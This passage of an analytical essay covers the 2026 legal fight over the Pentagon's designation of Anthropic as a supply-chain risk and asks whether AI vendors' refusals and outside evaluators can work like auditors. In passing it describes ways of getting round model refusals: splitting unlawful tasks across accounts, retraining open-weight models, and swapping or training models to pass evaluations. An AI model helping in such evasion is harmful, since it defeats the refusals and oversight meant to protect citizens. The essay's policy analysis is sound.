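Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. Anthropic filed both challenges on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, data theft, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
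| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | The department won on September 25, by 2 to 1 |

Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's description of the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The judges did not want to manage the department's AI purchases during a war.

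In August, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which Congress wrote with hostile powers in mind. Michael's memo had warned of "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had it. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before using.

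By then the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. Its only remaining objection was that it distrusted Anthropic. Lin also found no record that officials had considered a milder measure, although the law required them to decide that none was reasonably available.

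The wording of § 4713 gave the department more latitude. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for instance, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

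The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives were irrelevant. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also thought it mattered little that Anthropic had no remote switch, because the department would need newer versions of Claude and the company would shape the behavior of each one.

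This reasoning links the two contractual bans to a different kind of restriction, the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude. The bans had no technical effect on Claude Gov, but a vendor that cared enough to insist on them might train a later version to refuse the banned uses, and testing might not reveal this before the model failed in use. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to any company that trains a model to decline requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that fits OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

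Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her reading seems closer to what Congress was worried about, though the majority can point out that Congress chose broader words in § 4713 than in § 3252.

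The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. As interpretations of two statutes, the rulings are compatible.

### Punished for refusing or for speaking?

The two courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, and the wording of the statutes cannot explain this disagreement. Both accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but they differed over whether the advocacy had caused the harm.

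Katsas reasoned from the timeline, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in 2025. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and they acted only when he refused the contract term.

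Lin used the same kind of argument but reached the opposite result. The two bans had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

Timing alone doesn't show whether the department was punishing Anthropic for its refusal or for its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence. If the department had only wanted an unrestricted model, it could have ended its contract, as Lin said it was free to do. Hegseth instead told contractors in his post to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military, which § 3252 gave him no power to do. Lin had to rule on that order, while the D.C. Circuit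 was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain. This may be partly why the D.C. Circuit majority more readily saw an ordinary contract dispute.

Lin also thought the government had contradicted itself by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential, days before calling the company a threat. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because a buyer that depends heavily on a product has the most to fear from a supplier that might withhold it. It is harder to explain why the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, reportedly began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

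The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting. The D.C. Circuit thought a later hearing was enough, because the department sent its supporting documents on March 19 and Hegseth considered the company's response before rejecting it on June 3.

### The petition for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to agree, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

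The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an argument they could adopt.

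For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban at other agencies and Hegseth's order against all other business with Anthropic. The administration is divided. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in September that a senior Pentagon official had stood by the exclusion despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

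### What the refusal cost

The department's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the full set of measures could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients. A $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. The department could drive away Anthropic's other customers, which a company dismissing its auditor cannot do, so the gain from pleasing the department (G in the rule G < p × L) included keeping all that other business.

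Some of that business began to leave. Before Lin intervened, defense contractors were reviewing their use of Claude, and many were looking to end it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which has no military role. Trade associations told the court that their members faced canceled contracts and had to redesign products they sold to the government.

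A contractor could drop Claude even if it had no doubts about the product. Suppose Claude saves a company $1 million a year, and the company earns $50 million a year from the department. If keeping Claude created a 3% chance of losing that business, the expected loss would be $1.5 million, which is more than Claude saves, so the company should switch. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

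The finance chief had forecast what would happen if every measure took full effect, and Lin suspended most of them within a month. By September, however, Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in describing the damage as large while it was asking judges to stop it. It also warned investors about the dispute in the prospectus for its public share offering in October. The warning is some evidence that the danger is real but little evidence of its size, because companies can be sued for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus.

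### Did buyers reward it?

The refusal also won Anthropic admirers. Downloads of the Claude app rose after the dispute became public, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company. But the app is free to download, and weeks of news coverage could have caused the rise even among people with no opinion about autonomous weapons. Goodwill among rivals' engineers might help Anthropic hire them, which could be worth more to it than the downloads.

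Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in 2026, but to tell whether buyers were paying for its willingness to refuse, we would need to estimate what it would have earned by accepting the department's terms. Suppose a vendor with $10 billion in annual sales would have reached $32 billion by agreeing. It refuses, loses $3 billion from government contractors and gains $1 billion from new customers who admire the refusal. Its sales still triple to $30 billion, but that is $2 billion less than if it had agreed.

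Better models and rising demand for AI could account for growth on that scale. Most businesses that buy Claude to write software or answer customers' questions will never want it to select military targets, so the two bans do not affect them. Lin's injunction also protected much of Anthropic's business for most of the year, so the revenue figures do not show the full losses the government tried to impose.

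A better test would compare the change in Anthropic's sales to buyers with no government work after February 27 with the change in its rivals' sales to similar buyers. Prices would be more direct evidence. Klein and Leffler's argument implies that if customers value Anthropic's refusal, some should be willing to pay more for Claude than for an equally capable model whose vendor accepts every lawful use.

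## Does the comparison with auditors hold for AI vendors?

The history of auditing is a useful guide to AI vendors only if four claims are true.

1. Refusals make a model more valuable to at least some of its buyers.
2. A buyer who dislikes a refusal can take its money to another vendor.
3. Outsiders seldom find out when a vendor helps with something it promised to refuse.
4. The remedies that made auditors stricter would work on vendors too.

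Two hypothetical buyers make the comparison easier to test. An accountable ministry keeps its country's tax, benefit and health records on an AI system, and wants citizens to trust that the system will not help the current government or a later one seize power unlawfully. A controlling ministry buys the same system and wants it to carry out any order an official gives.

### What each ministry would pay for

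The accountable ministry resembles an honest company that pays for a strict audit. A strict model will sometimes turn down lawful requests by mistake, and the ministry accepts that cost in return for trust. Let F be the yearly cost of mistaken refusals, T the yearly benefit if every citizen trusted the system, and b the share of that benefit the ministry actually gets. The strict model is the better purchase when

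b × T > F

Suppose the strict model's mistaken refusals cost the ministry $10 million a year, and full public trust would save it $40 million because more people would file their records online. The ministry should choose the strict model if doing so would secure more than a quarter of that saving. If citizens cannot know how the model behaves, the ministry will get almost none of the saving and still bear the $10 million cost.

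Citizens also have to believe that the refusals will outlast the minister who bought them. If the ministry could rewrite some of the limits, as the Department of War can under OpenAI's contract, citizens would still be relying on the ministry's good intentions.

Every refusal is a drawback for the controlling ministry. Some companies see audits the same way, but a listed company has to buy one. A ministry is generally free to buy a model that refuses nothing. It might also buy a strict model for show and use a more compliant one for work it wants to hide, much as companies with false accounts have bought audits from reputable firms.

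### Warning outsiders and withholding help

An auditor who refuses to give a clean opinion warns investors, though the accounts may still be false. An AI vendor's refusal leaves the buyer without help, which can matter even if nobody else hears about it. Anthropic made this argument in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave and why. Its reasoning was that people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove that check by doing their work.

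The argument is strongest for tasks that would need a vast staff without AI. If 50 million citizens each send 20 messages a day and a clerk can read 5,000, a ministry that wants to read everything needs 200,000 clerks, some of whom will object or talk to journalists. The argument is much weaker for arresting a few judges, which takes only a handful of willing people.

A vendor that refuses is therefore not certifying anything. Citizens have little reason to trust its assurance that it would refuse, because it has a product to sell. The accountable ministry needs an outside evaluator to examine the model and report what they find. That evaluator is the auditor's closest counterpart, and the vendor is in the position of the audited company.

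### Refusals trained for every customer

Anthropic's constitution lists a few things Claude should never do, whoever asks. One is helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate attempts to gain power even when the request comes from Anthropic.

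OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In a 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and that it would not let people use them to erode participation in civic processes. In October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Both companies wrote their own rules about what to refuse and can revise them, so the accountable ministry's citizens would want to know who could stop a revision.

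Training a refusal into a model avoids one weakness of auditing, which is that an audit partner decides each client's case separately, with that client's fee at stake. A vendor usually trains one model for all its customers, so a salesperson cannot close a deal by dropping a refusal. To weaken the refusal for one ministry, the vendor would have to weaken it for every customer, and many of them would notice.

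Custom models and contract exceptions let customers bargain with the vendor again. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov, for example, came with looser terms. Suppose a ministry offers a contract that would earn the vendor $100 million in profit, but exposure would cost the vendor $2 billion.

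| How the vendor could give way | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the model that all its customers use | 50% | $1 billion | Refuse |
| Train a separate model for the ministry | 2% | $40 million | Give way |

Many custom models are harmless. For example, a defense ministry may need to analyze weapons without a public model's restrictions on discussing them. But a vendor that already makes such exceptions can add a worse one without attracting much attention.

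### Finding another vendor

A ministry with several vendors to choose from can shop for one that will agree to its request, as banks shopped for ratings. Suppose five vendors sell equally good models and each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 33%, so the ministry has about a two-in-three chance of finding a willing vendor. It can also run a model whose developer has released the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior. Then no vendor can refuse, and the ministry's engineers can try to train the model to stop refusing.

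A law that bound every vendor would stop this kind of shopping. So would a joint refusal by vendors, like the one in July 2010, when all the rating agencies refused to let their ratings be quoted.

A refusal can also help by causing delay, because a new vendor may need many months of security vetting, as Anthropic did. A ministry that wants to overturn an election next month can't wait that long, so the delay may be enough to stop it. This doesn't apply if the ministry has already installed several vendors' models, which governments have ordinary reasons to do, such as not depending on one supplier.

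A state buyer can also punish a seller by driving away its other customers, as the Department of War tried to do to Anthropic. The accountable ministry could make its promise more believable by giving up this power, for example by supporting a law that requires a court to approve any decision to label a vendor a security risk.

Legal liability is also a weaker deterrent for AI vendors than for auditors. Auditors fear courts and regulators that are independent of their clients. A vendor asked to help with an unlawful seizure of power would have a client who might soon control the courts. Foreign courts or a later government could still punish the vendor, but that threat wouldn't deter it much unless it thought the attempt was likely to fail.

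### What outsiders can see

A public model is easier to check than an audit. Anyone with an account can make a forbidden request, see whether the model declines, and try again. If the model helps once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of catching it.

Unlawful requests are rarely so plain, however. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that people have split harmful work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. One official might ask for a list of judges' home addresses for a security review, while another asks for a draft emergency decree. Like an auditor, a model has to notice a breach before it can object. Training can make a model refuse almost every unlawful request it recognizes, but if it recognizes only 30% of them and refuses 99% of those, it still helps with about 70% of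 all unlawful requests.

The claim that outsiders seldom learn of wrongful compliance is mostly wrong for blunt requests to public models. It is probably truer of custom models on classified systems than it ever was of auditing. An auditor has a file that an inspector can open, but when a model runs on a closed government network, as with Claude Gov, even the vendor may not know what is happening.

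### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators could make this easier to see, but only if they will publish findings that a vendor dislikes. Brundage and colleagues report that most of the evaluators' work is funded by philanthropy and by payments from AI companies. They call payment by the companies "auditee pays" and warn that it could turn audits into rubber stamps. Several contributors work for evaluators, so they know these pressures well, but they also stand to gain if governments start requiring evaluations.

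Paying the evaluator the same fee whatever it finds would not be enough, in their view, because an evaluator may still expect future work or access to depend on a favorable report. Access matters more in AI evaluation than in auditing. A listed company that denies its auditor access to its books can't get the clean opinion it needs, whereas an AI company that denies an evaluator access usually loses much less, because most outside evaluations are voluntary. However, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to outside evaluation, at least where they can find a qualified evaluator.

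Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. Eight organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, its first standard, AEF-1, prohibits fees that depend on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and protects their freedom to choose their methods. AI companies are not obliged to hire evaluators who follow the standard.

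Even plain disclosure would be an improvement. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described their own circumstances, from 0 for no description to 2 for a comprehensive one. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid, where 17 of the 20 reports scored zero. Some were developers' reports on their own models, where the choice of evaluator is more obvious, but reports by outside evaluators and government institutes also scored zero.

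AI evaluators will find it hard to avoid depending on a few customers. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator that worked equally for four frontier AI companies would get 25% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of clients. The SEC thought 10% was "very high" for rating agencies, so a higher limit would be a significant concession.

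### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has avoided all fees from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and has a small contract from the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

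METR still has two ties to the industry. AI companies give it large amounts of free model use, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Some of its donors have also had links to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. Neither tie shows that anyone has tried to influence METR, and donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones.

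In 2026 Anthropic let METR measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

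METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check the assessment properly. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

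Like METR, auditors keep some material confidential, and investors never see their working papers. But unlike METR, auditors work to public standards, and PCAOB inspectors can read their files afterward. Brundage and colleagues cite the PCAOB's standard on disclaimers when they argue that evaluators should draw adverse inferences if a company withholds access without good reason. METR did the next best thing by disclosing that there were redactions and describing the abandoned check.

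METR corrected Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, but only mildly. The report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had just offered shares to the public, so it might not have minded hearing that its models were improving twice as fast.

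METR's judgments of Anthropic's safety case are better evidence of independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. Anthropic then gave METR more access, so at least one company has not punished an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

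Still, METR has admitted feeling the pressure. For an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says it did this, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, because it needed good working relationships with the companies. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stood by its conclusions, and an evaluator that wanted to please the companies would be unlikely to disclose all this. But any evaluator that a company can send away would face the same pressures, however it is funded.

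Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. The criticism is hard to answer when applied to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. It goes too far if it implies that METR's work is worthless, since the two critical reviews made public information that Anthropic's own reports had left out.

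### Which remedies would transfer

Assigning evaluators at random, as Gujarat did with auditors, would stop AI companies from choosing friendly ones, but it requires a pool of evaluators who can do the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI, and many organizations specialize. SecureBio, for example, specializes in biological risks and Apollo Research in deception. If there were enough evaluators, an assigning body could choose at random within each specialty.

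Companies would also have some fair objections to an outside evaluator reading their secrets. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A company could reasonably veto an evaluator with poor security, provided it had to give its reasons to the body that assigns evaluators.

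Somebody also has to choose the body that assigns evaluators, which is difficult when the customer is the state. Citizens would be no better off if the accountable ministry picked the evaluator. A court or a parliamentary audit office would be more credible, though the ministry would try to capture it too. Changes at the PCAOB since 2025 show how much a government can alter an inspector without abolishing it.

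Pooled pay would be easy to fund in AI. Brundage and colleagues list regulator-run funds, industry levies, and payments by insurers or businesses that use AI as options, but they don't yet recommend any because there is little evidence on how such arrangements perform. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of companies that together earn $100 billion a year would raise $100 million a year, more than METR raised in its recent funding drive. A fund could also pay for the model use that companies now provide for free.

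Insurers are attractive payers because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But they would care about harms that lead to claims, and a government that misuses a model against its own citizens may never produce one. Pooled funding of any kind also wouldn't solve METR's main difficulty, which is access, since METR already takes no money from the companies it evaluates. Evaluators would need a legal right of access that companies could not refuse, just as listed companies cannot refuse to pay their share of the PCAOB's budget.

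Rechecks seem to be the most promising practice to borrow from auditing, at least for refusals. A second evaluator can give the same model the same requests within days, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. The repeat tests need requests the company hasn't seen, because it could train its model to pass familiar ones.

The evaluator also has to test the model that people actually use. Brundage and colleagues describe providers updating models during an evaluation or swapping in weaker versions without notice. An inspector could compute a short digital fingerprint of the tested model's file and, during a surprise visit, compare it with the fingerprint of the copy on the accountable ministry's computers. A match would prove that nobody had changed the model, though not that the software around it was the same.

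Rechecks are less useful for the broader judgments that METR makes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to test. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If Cotra is right, a second team might disagree with the first without either being careless, as Moody's and S&P did over CDOs. Another evaluator allowed to read the evidence that Anthropic redacted could still judge whether METR's conclusion was reasonable.

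Limits on side services suit evaluators better than AI vendors. Congress could ban auditors from selling consulting to audit clients because an audit is a separate product from consulting. A vendor's refusals are part of the system it sells, so a rule can't separate the two. At most, a rule could keep the people who negotiate a government contract out of decisions about what the custom model will refuse, as US rules keep rating agencies' sales staff out of ratings.

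Some evaluators have other business interests that a rule could restrict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of its evaluators, and Accenture had announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it gains if companies trust Claude. An outright ban on evaluators with this kind of partnership would be reasonable because other evaluators have no such business.

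Job offers are harder to deal with. A member of the METR team had been discussing a role at Anthropic, and received an offer but declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Brundage and colleagues favor waiting periods like those for auditors, both for evaluators joining AI companies and for company employees becoming evaluators. But they worry about shrinking an already small pool of evaluators, and suggest that recent company employees could work on narrow technical questions without leading the evaluation.

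Requiring companies to disclose dismissals would be the easiest reform. At present an AI company can end an evaluation without telling anyone, an option METR has explicitly offered. The rule for auditors could apply almost unchanged. A company that ended an evaluation early, or narrowed it partway through, would have four business days to disclose this, and the evaluator could publish a reply. As in auditing, though, the rule would not help if the evaluator never asked for the awkward data, because there would then be no dismissal to disclose.

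The equivalent for vendors would be a public register of custom models and contract exceptions. It would record each time a customer has a refusal removed or drops a vendor over one. Entries that would reveal military secrets could go to a parliamentary committee instead. The accountable ministry should welcome the register because it needs citizens to know what its model will refuse, but the controlling ministry would probably claim that every entry was secret.
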